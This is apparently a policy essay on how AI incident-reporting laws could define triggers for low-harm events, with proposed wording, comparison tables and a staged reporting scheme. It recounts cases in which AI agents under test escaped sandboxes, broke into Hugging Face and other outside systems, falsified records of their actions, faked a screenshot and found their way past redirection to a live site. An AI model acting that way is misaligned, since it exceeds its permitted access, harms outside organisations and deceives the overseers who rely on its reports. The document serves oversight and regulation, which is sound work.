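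Suppose again that a report costs a developer $1 million. If the developer stays silent and someone finds out, it pays that $1 million plus California's maximum penalty of $1 million. Reporting therefore saves money only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. Under New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations, the chance would have to be above 25%. Nobody knows the real chance for low-harm incidents in internal use, because the ones that stay hidden can't be counted. It may well be below 50%, given that the organisations affected by Anthropic's first three disclosed break-ins hadn't noticed them. Gentler treatment of companies that report would help, but it would work much better if staying silent were also riskier.

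### Secrets, lawsuits and public alarm

A good incident report describes a weakness, and an attacker could use that description. A report filed in the first days might describe how agents escaped from a sandbox before the company has closed the route. It might also reveal how the company trains or tests its models, which its competitors would like to know. Arnold and Llerena accept that these risks are real and want clear confidentiality rules. A government office that collects these reports also becomes a more attractive target for hackers, so it needs good security as well as confidentiality rules.

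Keeping reports secret also has risks. OpenAI's agents left their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw, and other organisations may run the same software. Any that do remain exposed if only one developer and one state office know about the flaw. Arnold and Llerena would let the government warn vulnerable companies where appropriate. A short first report can also leave out the technical details, although officials will learn less from it.

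Companies also fear that a report will be used against them in court. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2025) suggested that breach notices in Europe had levelled off because organisations were wary of the investigations, fines and compensation claims that might follow. Notices rose by 22% in the next survey, so fear of lawsuits is at most part of the explanation. Direct claims over low-harm incidents should usually be small because the losses are small, although investors might sue over a fall in the share price. People whose data a model has stolen have a legitimate interest in finding out, and a law that kept every fact in a report out of court would protect the company partly by weakening their claims.

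Frequent reports of agents escaping or breaking into computers could alarm the public even if each incident did little damage. Critics of SB 1047 called its supporters "doomers", according to Wiener. A mistaken report can also harm someone's reputation, as Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader, found when he was falsely reported for money laundering.

California keeps incident reports confidential, so lowering its threshold would not necessarily put more incidents in the news. The high threshold did not prevent the alarming stories of 2026, and because of it, officials had to answer questions about incidents that nobody had clearly been required to report to them.

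## How to write a trigger that does not depend on harm

A death or an injury is a convenient trigger because a company can usually find out quickly whether one has happened. A legislature that wants reports of low-harm incidents needs another trigger that staff can check almost as easily. The five main candidates are a list of named events, the harm an event could have caused, the failure of a safeguard, evidence of a new dangerous capability, and surprise. The sample wording below illustrates each kind and doesn't come from any bill.

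### A list of named events

> A frontier developer shall report any event in which someone copies the weights of a frontier model without authorisation, or in which a frontier model enters an outside organisation's computer systems without permission or gets out of a test environment.

A trigger can list events that must be reported whether or not they cause harm. British employers already use a list like this for cranes and scaffolding. For AI incidents, an engineer can usually tell from the logs whether a listed event happened, without estimating how much harm it could have caused. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report at least model theft and loss of control "even in the absence of harm".

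The wording still needs limits. A drafter could require a usable copy of a model's weights, which would exclude a departing employee who takes home a tenth of them, since that part is useless without the rest. A report is probably worthwhile if an agent loads one web page through a badly configured connection before an engineer closes it. This looks just as trivial, but the trouble at OpenAI in May also began with agents that had only got online.

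The bigger weakness of a list is that it covers only what its drafters thought of. For example, an item about entering a system without permission would not clearly cover a model that submits a false visa application on the State Department's website, because anyone can open that site. A drafter working in 2025 would have been unlikely to add a separate item for filing false government forms.

### Harm that an event could have caused

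> A frontier developer shall report any event that would be likely to cause death, serious injury or more than $10 million in damage if it happened again, with the same or a similar model, in less fortunate circumstances.

This trigger adapts the American rule on medical device malfunctions. It would cover dangerous events that are not on any list, and the phrase "similar model" extends it to a retired model's successors.

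A trigger based on what could have happened needs a limit, because with enough bad luck almost any event could end in disaster. One way to limit the guesswork is to imagine a different target but keep the model's actions and the developer's safeguards as they were. For example, 15 systems ran the malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded. If the package had been popular, the same actions could have compromised thousands of systems, so under this rule the developer would have to report the event.

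The word "likely" is harder to fix. A pump manufacturer has thousands of identical pumps and can estimate how often a fault would hurt someone, whereas an AI developer may have seen the event only once. The developer will also be tempted to choose a low estimate. HSE, the British workplace regulator, wants to delete a similar condition from its rules on diving because companies use it to avoid reporting.

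### A failed safeguard

> A frontier developer shall report any event in which a safeguard described in its safety framework did not work, whether or not harm followed.

This wording follows the American nuclear rules, so the developer doesn't have to predict anything. Under it, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, when a team noticed agents on the internet, and again in early July, when agents took over a server.

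AI safeguards often fail at a low, steady rate. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests lets one in a hundred through, and nobody would want a report on each. The rule could require a report only if someone defeats the filter completely or its success rate falls below what the developer has claimed.

The developer also writes its own safety framework, so it could report fewer incidents by describing fewer safeguards. A company that never had a safeguard would have no failure of it to report. For example, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a check on their answers that the company had not built. The law or a regulator would have to set a minimum list of safeguards to close this gap, such as a sealed network for hacking tests and a reliable way to stop every agent in a run.

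### A new dangerous capability

> A frontier developer shall report the first time a frontier model shows an ability that the developer's safety framework classes as dangerous.

An amendment that SB 53's author accepted in July 2025 and later removed would have worked roughly this way. Arnold and Llerena also include information "indicative of advanced capabilities in high-risk domains like bio and cyber". This trigger can give the earliest warning, because a test may reveal an ability before a model has used it on anyone.

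A new capability is not really an incident trigger, because a capability is a hazard, and whether a developer has to report it depends on how hard the developer looks for it. Capabilities also tend to grow gradually. If a model succeeds at 5% of a set of difficult attacks in March, 20% in May and 60% in July, the developer can choose which month to report as the one when the capability first appeared. A fixed score on a named test would settle the date, but models might soon reach the maximum score, and the law would then be out of date.

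### Surprise

> A frontier developer shall report any event involving a frontier model that would likely change a reasonable official's view of the risks.

As a general principle, Arnold and Llerena favour basing reporting on the information "most likely to update the government or public's understanding of risks". This trigger fits the purpose of reporting better than the others do, because a report that doesn't change anyone's understanding has little value. It would also cover strange events that the rule's drafters didn't foresee.

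Surprise is a very weak legal test, because a company doesn't know what officials believe and can always say that it expected the event. A law could make surprise easier to check by tying it to what the company has already written. Developers in California publish safety frameworks and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. The law could require them to report any event that contradicts a statement in those documents. For example, if a framework states that a sandbox cuts models off from the internet and a model gets online, the company would have to report it, even if it claimed to have expected it. Companies might respond by making vaguer statements, so this version works only if the state also requires specific ones.

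### Why "deception" and "loss of control" come too late

The state laws already name a model deceiving its developer and a model escaping control. Both are harder to use as triggers than they sound, because someone has to investigate before concluding that either has happened.

When OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were responsible, OpenAI knew that the agents had left the sandbox and entered another company's systems. It was much harder to say whether they had deceived anyone. An agent that records the wrong command may be hiding something or may have made a mistake, and investigators have to read its reasoning to tell the difference. Arnold and Llerena call deception "notoriously hard to define", especially if the definition depends on what an agent intended. METR published its evidence of falsified records on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI's call to Hugging Face, while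 California's deadline for a report is 15 days.

"Loss of control" has the same problem. It ordinarily means that a developer cannot promptly stop a model, so whether the term applies depends on how long stopping the model took and how difficult it was. Arnold and Llerena, drawing on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper, list this among the facts still missing in July. The break-in had been over for a week by the time OpenAI connected its agents to it. One lawyer could argue that the company had lost control for days, and another could reply that it was able to stop the test at any moment but hadn't noticed that it needed to.

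A court may not settle these meanings soon. California's Attorney General has sued OpenAI over the breach. According to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the Attorney General claims that the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing. A judge could decide those claims without interpreting SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

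A trigger works better if it names facts that an engineer can check on the first day and leaves the conclusions for later.

| Conclusion that needs an investigation | Fact that staff can check early |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer | The model's record of its actions doesn't match the machine's own log |
| The developer lost control | The model used a network or account outside its permissions, or kept running after staff tried to stop it |
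| Catastrophic risk has materially increased | The model entered a system on a list of critical kinds, such as a hospital's or a software registry's |

These facts are only proxies. A mismatch between two logs may be a harmless bug, and a developer might have to report it before finding that out. That seems reasonable if the report is short and the developer can correct it afterwards. Arnold and Llerena would similarly let a wide set of events trigger brief reports and reserve more onerous disclosures for the narrow categories in today's laws.

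European law has the same difficulty. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that to use the EU's trigger for breaches of fundamental rights obligations, a company must first map every relevant obligation, then work out what would infringe each one, and then find signs of infringement that would show up in its own data.

### The always-notify list and the four questions

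Public health officials have long had to decide whether a few unusual cases deserve an international alert. The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in their current form in 2005, give them a list and a test for making that decision.

The list contains a handful of diseases that a government must always notify to the WHO, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza. A single case is enough. For other events, officials answer four questions:

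- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Officials must always apply the questions to some well-known diseases, such as cholera and yellow fever, but need not always notify the WHO about them.

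Requiring only two yes answers out of four makes the test hard to evade, because a health ministry that disputes one answer may still have to notify because of the others. California's deception category is easier to evade. All its conditions must be met, so a developer that can plausibly dispute one of them has no duty to report.

The questions would need rewriting for AI. A version for developers might read:

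- Did the event cause serious harm, or could it easily have done so?
- Was it unusual or unexpected?
- Could the same thing happen at other developers?
- Does anyone outside the company need to act, for example by replacing passwords or checking records?

For the Hugging Face breach, the answer to at least three of the four questions is clearly yes. For the false visa applications, it is yes to two, since they were unexpected and the State Department had to check what it had received. A crashed chatbot would normally get no yes answers. Each question is still vague, and a determined company could answer no to all four, but it would have to defend four answers instead of one.

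Gomez and colleagues borrowed the always-notify idea for their framework, which sorts AI incidents by whether they need an international response. Three kinds of event are automatically placed in the highest category: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of developer control. They consider acting before harm justified when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

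Model theft fits these conditions well. The developer can tell that someone has taken a copy but not what the thief does with it, and it can't get the copy back. The likelihood of severe harm depends on the model. But the conditions are too strict for a routine domestic report, because they were written for urgent international escalation, and a short report to a state office takes much less work.

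The researchers tried their framework on ten cases, some real and some constructed. It escalated five, sent a lower-level alert about two and discarded three. One of the discarded cases was an alleged ricin plot, even though help with such weapons is on the automatic list. A case involving an autonomous agent, in the "loss of control" category, led only to an alert. Someone therefore still has to decide whether an event belongs on an automatic list, and broad entries such as "loss of control" leave the most room for disagreement.

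### Numbers and grouping, from European banking

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major failures of their computer systems. Its thresholds are mostly numbers. Gomez and colleagues list several:

- the incident affects more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients;
- it lasts longer than 24 hours;
- it affects two or more EU countries;
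- it costs more than €100,000.

A firm generally has to cross more than one of these thresholds. They are far below California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and a firm can check most of them without a lawyer. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the gap with a breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm but falls far short of California's figures.

An AI law could count other things, such as the outside organisations a model entered, the passwords it took, or the hours that passed before the developer noticed. The Hugging Face breach would have exceeded a 24-hour limit on detection time several times over. But these numbers measure how large an incident was, and a small one can be the most alarming. For example, an agent that spent ten minutes inside one water plant's control system would fall below most such limits.

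DORA also requires firms to group incidents that have the same root cause and assess them together. This catches small incidents that add up and prevents duplicate reports about large ones. For example, Anthropic's first three disclosed break-ins all came through the same contractor's test environment. Each might well fall below a numerical threshold, but together they are a single failure that exposed three organisations, and one report could cover it.

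Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shared cause (technical, capability and contextual), each with its own time window. A developer can group incidents by cause only if it logs those too small to report and investigates them enough to have some idea of what caused them.

The same paper also shows that adding incidents together doesn't help if the severity scale leaves out the kind of harm they cause. Its test cases included the sexualised deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might rate two or three on a five-point scale, and the researchers thought the whole pattern deserved four or five. But when they applied the scale's own numerical descriptions, the pattern scored no higher than three in any category, because the scale had no good measure of distress or lost dignity.

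### Six cases

The table applies the five triggers, as worded above, to six cases. The stolen model is a complete copy that nobody is known to have used. In the stopped attempt, an agent in a sealed test tries to attack a hospital's server and the network barrier blocks it. In the coding case, which Arnold and Llerena describe from an earlier METR report, a model told to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. The software fault is an update that takes a chatbot offline for an hour.

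| Case | Named events | Potential harm | Failed safeguard | New capability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Report | Probably report | Report | Arguable | Report |
| False visa applications | Unclear | No report | Depends on the framework | No report | Probably report |
| Stolen model, no known misuse | Report | Probably report | Report | No report | Report |
| Dangerous attempt stopped inside the test | No report | Depends on whether the barrier would hold again | No report | Possible | Perhaps the first time |
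| Cheating on a coding task | No report | No report | No report | No report | No report |
| Routine software fault | No report | No report | Only if it disables a safeguard | No report | No report |

The breach that California's law did not clearly cover is the easiest case for these triggers to cover. Only the capability trigger leaves real doubt about coverage, because OpenAI was running a hacking test and could say that it already knew its models were good at hacking. A legislature could therefore cover an event like this one with almost any trigger that doesn't require an injury.

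The triggers also agree about the coding cheat, though the reason is less obvious. The attack on Hugging Face had much the same motive, since it was also an attempt to do well on a test by improper means, but the agents in that July attack crossed a boundary into someone else's systems. METR had reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so a duty to report every instance would flood an office with reports of what it already knew.

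Arnold and Llerena write that deception alone should be enough to trigger a report. A fake screenshot is plainly an attempt to mislead someone, so their rule, read literally, would make developers report it and all similar cases. They would need to limit the rule, perhaps to deception that hides access to a forbidden system or disables monitoring.

### The cases where the triggers disagree

Theft of a model shows most clearly why the capability trigger can't stand alone. A theft reveals nothing new about what the model can do, yet officials would badly want to know that a criminal or a foreign government might have a copy. The potential-harm wording also fits a little awkwardly, because the danger is that somebody uses the stolen copy, not that the theft happens again. Naming theft in the law avoids both problems. Theft is rare and fairly easy to verify, so this should add few reports.

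The visa applications are a harder case. A single incomplete form that officials never processed is hardly worth an official's time, but the same model behaviour produced 20 of them over several months. A sensible answer is to group incidents by cause. The company would record one stray form in its own log, and if the same cause produced another, it would file a single report covering the series. Under that rule, if Anthropic had been looking for such incidents, it would have had something to report by August.

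People who otherwise agree are split on whether developers should have to report attempts that were stopped. GovAI recommends requiring reports of near misses, which include stopped attempts. The argument for including them comes from OpenAI's timeline. An agent tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, and others had succeeded by 26 May. Under a rule that excluded failed attempts, the warning would have come more than two weeks later.

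The argument against a trigger that does not depend on harm is that it could produce too many reports. Developers deliberately run tests in which agents attack systems, and a good barrier may stop thousands of attempts a month. An exemption for behaviour that the test was meant to produce would remove most of these cases. The remaining cases, such as an agent attacking a real hospital when its task was to break into a practice server, could still be common.

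Reporting a rate may suit these events better than reporting each one. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar approach for continuing harms that have no clear beginning, such as the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users. They borrow it from banks, which compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. The useful signal is an abnormal change in frequency, severity or who is affected. A developer could likewise include the number of blocked escape attempts per 100,000 test runs in its regular summaries, and file a separate report if that rate doubled. Someone would have to check that the developer hadn't set its normal level high to avoid filing reports.

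Under one trigger, a routine fault becomes reportable if it switches off a safeguard. This seems right, because an update that takes a chatbot offline is only an inconvenience, while one that silently disables the alarm on a hacking test leaves the developer unable to detect what the alarm was meant to catch, even if nothing goes wrong that day.

### What the live proposals would change

Most current proposals would make more events reportable, but they vary greatly in scope and in how precisely they are worded.

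OpenAI's August proposal, which would make developers monitor models in training and evaluation, is the narrowest. Its definition of a serious incident, as The Next Web quotes it, covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. The word "could" means the definition would include failed attempts. But the conduct has to threaten both the controls and the data, so the definition would exclude a model that got past a company's security and altered its files without reading anything confidential.

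The phrase "third party" excludes even more. Agents that took over OpenAI's own server in July would not have harmed a third party, and neither would someone who stole OpenAI's weights. Of the six cases, the definition clearly covers only the Hugging Face breach, though it may also cover the stopped attempt on the hospital. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is new to policymakers.

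GovAI's September brief recommends expanding mandatory reporting "to include near misses" and to cover incidents that models cause "during training, evaluation, and internal use". In California, the near-miss change would matter much more, because SB 53 already applies to internal models and its injury requirement kept most of the 2026 incidents out. In Europe, where lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers testing, adding incidents from training, evaluation and internal use could matter just as much. Extending a law to testing would achieve very little if the law still required an injury.

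The California administration published its own recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency developed them with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, which had told legislators in August that the breach did not meet the threshold. The official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), describes the proposal only as "Expand safety incident reporting" and gives no trigger or threshold. It is far more specific about what the state should be able to do after an incident, including ordering a company to shut down a dangerous model at once.

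On 7 December, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), states that the bill expands reporting to include "recent loss-of-control incidents from this past summer". The bill would also shorten the ordinary deadline from 15 days to 24 hours.

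That description makes the purpose clear, and the Hugging Face breach is certainly among the incidents Bauer-Kahan has in mind. It is less clear whether the description covers the others. Nineteen of the false visa applications date from August, but many people would call them misbehaviour rather than a loss of control. A stolen model isn't a loss-of-control incident in the same sense, because a thief took it and it didn't escape by itself. If the bill keeps "loss of control" as a legal test, it will need a definition that a company can apply within 24 hours, long before any investigation is complete. A shorter deadline means the trigger has to rely more on facts that are visible at once.

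AB 1 would also cover more companies, because it lowers the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on the bill, *RTFB* (2026). He strongly supports the bill but expects its technical problems to be fixed. The state's Department of Justice co-sponsors it, and several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly backed it. By the time any version could reach the governor's desk, Xavier Becerra will have succeeded Governor Newsom. A federal law that overrides state rules on AI development could still displace the bill.

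### Who should be able to change the list

Any trigger a legislature picks will become outdated. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on carrying out the law, predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more consequential as models improve.

California's Office of Emergency Services can't currently change the definition itself, so the Legislature has to pass a new law, which takes time. Nearly five months passed between the July breach and the introduction of AB 1, and the new session doesn't begin in earnest until 4 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend "narrowly scoped rulemaking authority", which would let an agency refine the list within limits the legislature sets.

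An earlier draft of SB 53 offers a model for such a power. It let the Attorney General update the definition of "large developer" as the technology changed. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, no update could bring in "less well-resourced developers, or developers significantly behind the frontier" unless the Legislature agreed. The final version dropped the power. Instead, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, the Department of Technology may offer the Legislature guidance on which companies the law should cover.

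This power carries risks. Companies face penalties for failing to report, so they need to know in advance what counts, and an agency that could add any event might go well beyond what legislators voted for. It could also remove events. The US road safety regulator loosened its crash-reporting order in 2025 partly so that companies could develop faster, and a state office under similar pressure might quietly drop the events that embarrass companies most.

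Regulators who can't revise a list may be stuck with its omissions, as Britain was for 13 years with a list that left out tunnels and wind farms. Rulemaking could also address the complaint business groups made in 2025 that SB 53's triggers were vague. After a statute passes, an agency can publish worked examples, define "test environment" in technical terms and correct a definition that produces useless reports.

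A workable compromise would be for the law itself to set a short list of core events that the agency could not remove, such as model theft, unauthorised access to outsiders' systems and escape from a test environment. The agency could add other events after public consultation, but only if they resembled something that had already happened. Each addition would lapse after two years unless the agency renewed it, and the agency could retire it sooner if officials came to understand that type of event well. Additions would apply only to events that happened after the additions were published.

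California, New York and Illinois now share a single definition, but if an agency in each state had this power, the states could soon have three different lists. New York's law already has a section on rulemaking authority and California's has almost none, so the two laws could begin to diverge even if neither legislature acts.

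## Who reports, how fast, to whom and with what protection

How low the reporting threshold can sensibly go depends on the other terms of the law. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can cover more incidents if each report is less burdensome. For example, requiring a report of every escape from a test environment is reasonable if each report takes an engineer half an hour, but hard to defend if each one takes a month and ends in a lawsuit.

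The break-even rule for reports (*p > c / V*) gives a rough idea of how much wider the trigger can be. Suppose an informative report is worth $1 million. If a report costs $5,000 to write and read, it is worth making when the event has more than a one-in-200 chance of being informative. A short form that costs $250 lowers the break-even chance to one in 4,000. But officials also learn less from a short form. If an informative short form is worth only a tenth as much, the break-even chance is one in 400, and most of the advantage is lost. Officials can recover much of it if they have the power to ask for more detail on the few notices that interest them.

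### A staged scheme

A law can keep most reports quick to file by requiring more detail only for events that warrant it. In the illustrative scheme below, a simple notice is followed by a fuller report, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, and the deadlines are similar to those in European aviation.

| Stage | When it is due | Which low-harm events | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe the event happened, or 24 hours if someone outside needs to act | An agent enters an outsider's systems, escapes onto the internet or takes over the developer's own servers; someone steals a model's weights | Half a page |
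| Full account | 30 days after containment, with corrections for three months | Any of those events that affected outsiders or that the developer can't explain, and any others officials ask about | As long as the explanation needs |
| Pooled report | Every quarter | Blocked escape attempts, stray actions on public websites, safeguards that staff found switched off before any agent took advantage | A table of counts with short notes |

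Suppose that on Saturday 6 March 2027 an agent in a coding test finds an open network connection. It logs in to a university's computing cluster with a password that a student left in a public file, and runs its own work there for nine hours without copying anything. A monitoring tool flags the traffic on Tuesday morning, and by noon an engineer has confirmed the source. The university needs to change a password, so the notice is due by noon on Wednesday. It might read:

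> On 6 March an agent under test left its environment and used an account on the university's computing cluster for about nine hours. We stopped the test at 11.40 on 9 March and told the university at 12.30. We do not yet know how the agent got out or whether others did the same. We are keeping all logs from the test.

The developer can write this notice without deciding whether the agent deceived anyone. An official can check that the university knows and look for similar notices from other companies.

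Engineers close the connection and finish checking the other tests on 12 March, so the full account is due on 11 April. They find that a contractor reused an old configuration file and that three other agents each loaded a web page through the same connection. Those three escapes share a cause with the break-in, so the developer covers all four incidents in one account.

During the same quarter, the network barrier blocks 212 escape attempts in 90,000 test runs, and one agent posts a question on a public forum without being asked to. The developer does not need to send a separate notice for either and includes both in its report for January to March. An official would probably ask about the blocked attempts only if their rate had risen sharply.

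The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would keep many of these events out of a mandatory system. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary sharing is generally better for near misses and other early signals. It warns that broad mandatory triggers could make important reports harder to spot and discourage companies from sharing warnings.

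The forum has run its own voluntary channel since March 2025, when its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It says the channel has led to concrete safety improvements but gives no examples. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet in May, and Anthropic began searching its old tests only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. Either OpenAI did not share the May events with other members, or the news did not prompt Anthropic to look.

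### What officials can do by each deadline

A short deadline makes sense only if the recipient can use the information that quickly.

| Time since the developer learned of the event | What the developer probably knows | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | An agent went somewhere it shouldn't have | Help reach the victim, connect the event to an unexplained attack, coordinate an emergency response |
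| 72 hours | Roughly how far the agent got and whether it has stopped | Warn other developers, tell the company to keep its evidence, ask when it will restart the test |
| 15 days | How the agent got out, and some of the causes | Question the company and decide whether to investigate |
| Each quarter | How often such events happen | Compare developers, look for trends, revise the list of reportable events |

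The case for a 24-hour deadline is strongest in emergencies. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, would give developers 24 hours to report events that bear on national security, so that a government agency could coordinate containment. The first report would briefly cover the events leading up to the incident, its effects and the company's response. Ortega cites American biology laboratories, which have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health when an organism escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill. This is a good precedent for reporting an AI system's escape from a sandbox.

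Ortega's proposal covers extreme threats from models already in public use. For a low-harm incident in testing, a 24-hour deadline is justified mainly when an outsider has to act, for example by replacing stolen passwords. The ASSURE Act, a bill before California's Legislature, would make 24 hours the ordinary deadline. That could work if the first report is as short as the notice about the university, but not if the developer has to finish an analysis first.

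The Frontier Model Forum similarly objects that deadlines lead to unreliable reports when they assume a company has already found the root cause. The Hugging Face breach supports this, because a full account after 15 days might well have given the wrong motive for the attack, which METR corrected only in late August.

Reporting deadlines also don't shorten the delay before an incident is detected, which can be the longest. Hoefer uses the false murder tip to distinguish when an incident happens, when it is detected and when it is reported. Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip, then told the police within about two weeks. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the two weeks, because the two months depended on monitoring.

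A deadline would have made a large difference in an Australian case. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A first notice is meant to prevent this delay, and a law should also specify where to send it. Ortega suggests designated contacts on both sides and a 24-hour phone line.

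### What a full account should cover

Arnold and Llerena list the questions they wanted OpenAI to answer in July. A form for the full account could ask for:

- **The test environment.** How did the developer isolate the model, how hard was it to escape, and did the model have fewer safeguards than the public version?
- **The incentives.** What instructions did the model have, and did the task put strong pressure on it to misbehave?
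- **Detection and response.** How did the company find out, how long did that take, how hard was it to stop the model, and when did the company tell the people affected?
- **Earlier signs.** Had the company seen similar incidents?
- **What comes next.** Is any harm continuing, when will testing restart, and with what new precautions?
- **Remaining uncertainty.** What does the company still not know about the model's abilities, the risks or its own security?

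The question about incentives is easy to overlook but may be the most useful for comparing incidents. Many of the agents in OpenAI's test had no honest way to succeed. In October an evaluation company, Trajectory Labs, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched for nonexistent answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and twice found their way back to the real one.

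Two incidents are too few to show that impossible tasks cause break-ins. But if every report included whether the task was solvable, an official could test that idea across dozens of cases, and evaluators might be able to fix the problem with little effort.

The form should also ask for the source of each important fact. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. A statement that an agent "copied no files" is much stronger if it comes from the server's log than from the agent's own account.

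### Four possible recipients

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State emergency office | Already receives reports in California and can coordinate an emergency response | Little power over AI companies |
| Federal security agency | Can handle secrets and threats that cross state lines | May put national security ahead of other harms |
| Technical institute, such as NIST | Can understand the reports, and companies have little to fear from it | Can't order a company to change anything |
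| Independent investigation body | Can look for causes without defending a company or a policy | Someone would have to create and fund it |

California's choice of its emergency office fits disasters better than low-harm incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, notes that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. The office can at least build expertise, and Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, now works there.

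In New York, developers report to DIGIT, a new office that specialises in digital technology. It opened a portal on 10 November where large frontier developers must register by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Registration gives officials a list of who must report, and without one they can't tell which companies have filed nothing. In January 2026 LawAI could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI.

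A federal agency is the better recipient for anything that touches national security. A technical institute that can't fine anyone is more attractive for near misses. NIST is already working on the subject. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, which lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI.)

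CSET wants an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, partly because some facts are hard to discover by the time of the first report. That agency doesn't have to receive the reports itself. Companies could file each report once, with a single office that passes serious cases to investigators, security cases to federal agencies and technical lessons to NIST. The office would need enough staff to read the reports, and the Frontier Model Forum sensibly recommends building up that capacity alongside the reporting duty.

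### Confidential reports and public disclosures

New York, like California, exempts incident reports from its public records law. This is sound policy for a first notice, because the notice could help an attacker and may contain errors.

The argument for confidentiality weakens once the developer has fixed the problem. Arnold and Llerena point out that much of the best analysis in July came from people outside government, including academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, who could question OpenAI's account because it was public. A confidential report would have reached only a few officials. Permanent secrecy would also let an agency ignore a warning without anyone noticing.

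A reasonable compromise is to keep first notices and pooled reports confidential but publish a summary of each full account once the fix is in place. The company could ask officials to remove technical details that would help an attacker, but the summary would still have to say that the incident happened, how long detection took and whether there were earlier signs. Some companies would write their accounts more cautiously if they knew that even a summary would be published, which is a good reason not to publish the whole account.

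People whose systems a model has entered shouldn't have to wait for a public report to learn about it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as three separate practices. A law could also separate them and require that affected parties be told first.

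Governments also need to share reports with each other, because an AI agent can break into a system in any country. After the Hugging Face breach, EU officials could have had a formal report that California officials lacked. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. They also suggest that American officials draw on the UK AI Security Institute's expertise. Each extra recipient makes leaks more likely, so governments should probably share selected findings and leave out details the recipient doesn't need.

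### GovAI's recommendations on what happens next

A report is the company's own account of an incident. In its September brief, GovAI recommends several ways to check that account and act on it.

GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR's work on the Hugging Face breach shows the value of outside investigators, but METR worked by invitation, and OpenAI had a say in what the work covered. An investigator with legal authority could set its own scope without worrying about whether companies would invite it back.

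The main objection is that few people can do this work. METR's small team, for example, could not read all the transcripts. An investigator with legal powers may also have to deal with more lawyers and get less help from engineers. Investigating every low-harm incident would be impossible, so "sufficiently serious" needs its own definition. One option is to investigate when outsiders suffered an intrusion, when the developer can't explain the cause, or when the same failure happens again.

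**Tracing actions to an agent.** GovAI wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. Hugging Face could see that AI agents were attacking it but not whose they were. Developers could, for example, register with a government office the network addresses they use for testing, or attach a signed label to their agents' traffic, so that a victim could find out within hours whom to call. Labels would work best for careless agents, such as the one that filed visa applications. An agent that is trying to hide may remove its label or route its traffic through someone else's machine, and a criminal running an open model would never add one.

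**Preserving data.** GovAI proposes specifying which data developers must preserve, because evidence can be lost if nobody has a duty to keep it. Anthropic did not find the transcripts of one January break-in until August. If it had deleted its test records after six months, the break-in might have gone unnoticed. A year seems a sensible minimum for keeping records of tests in which agents can run code.

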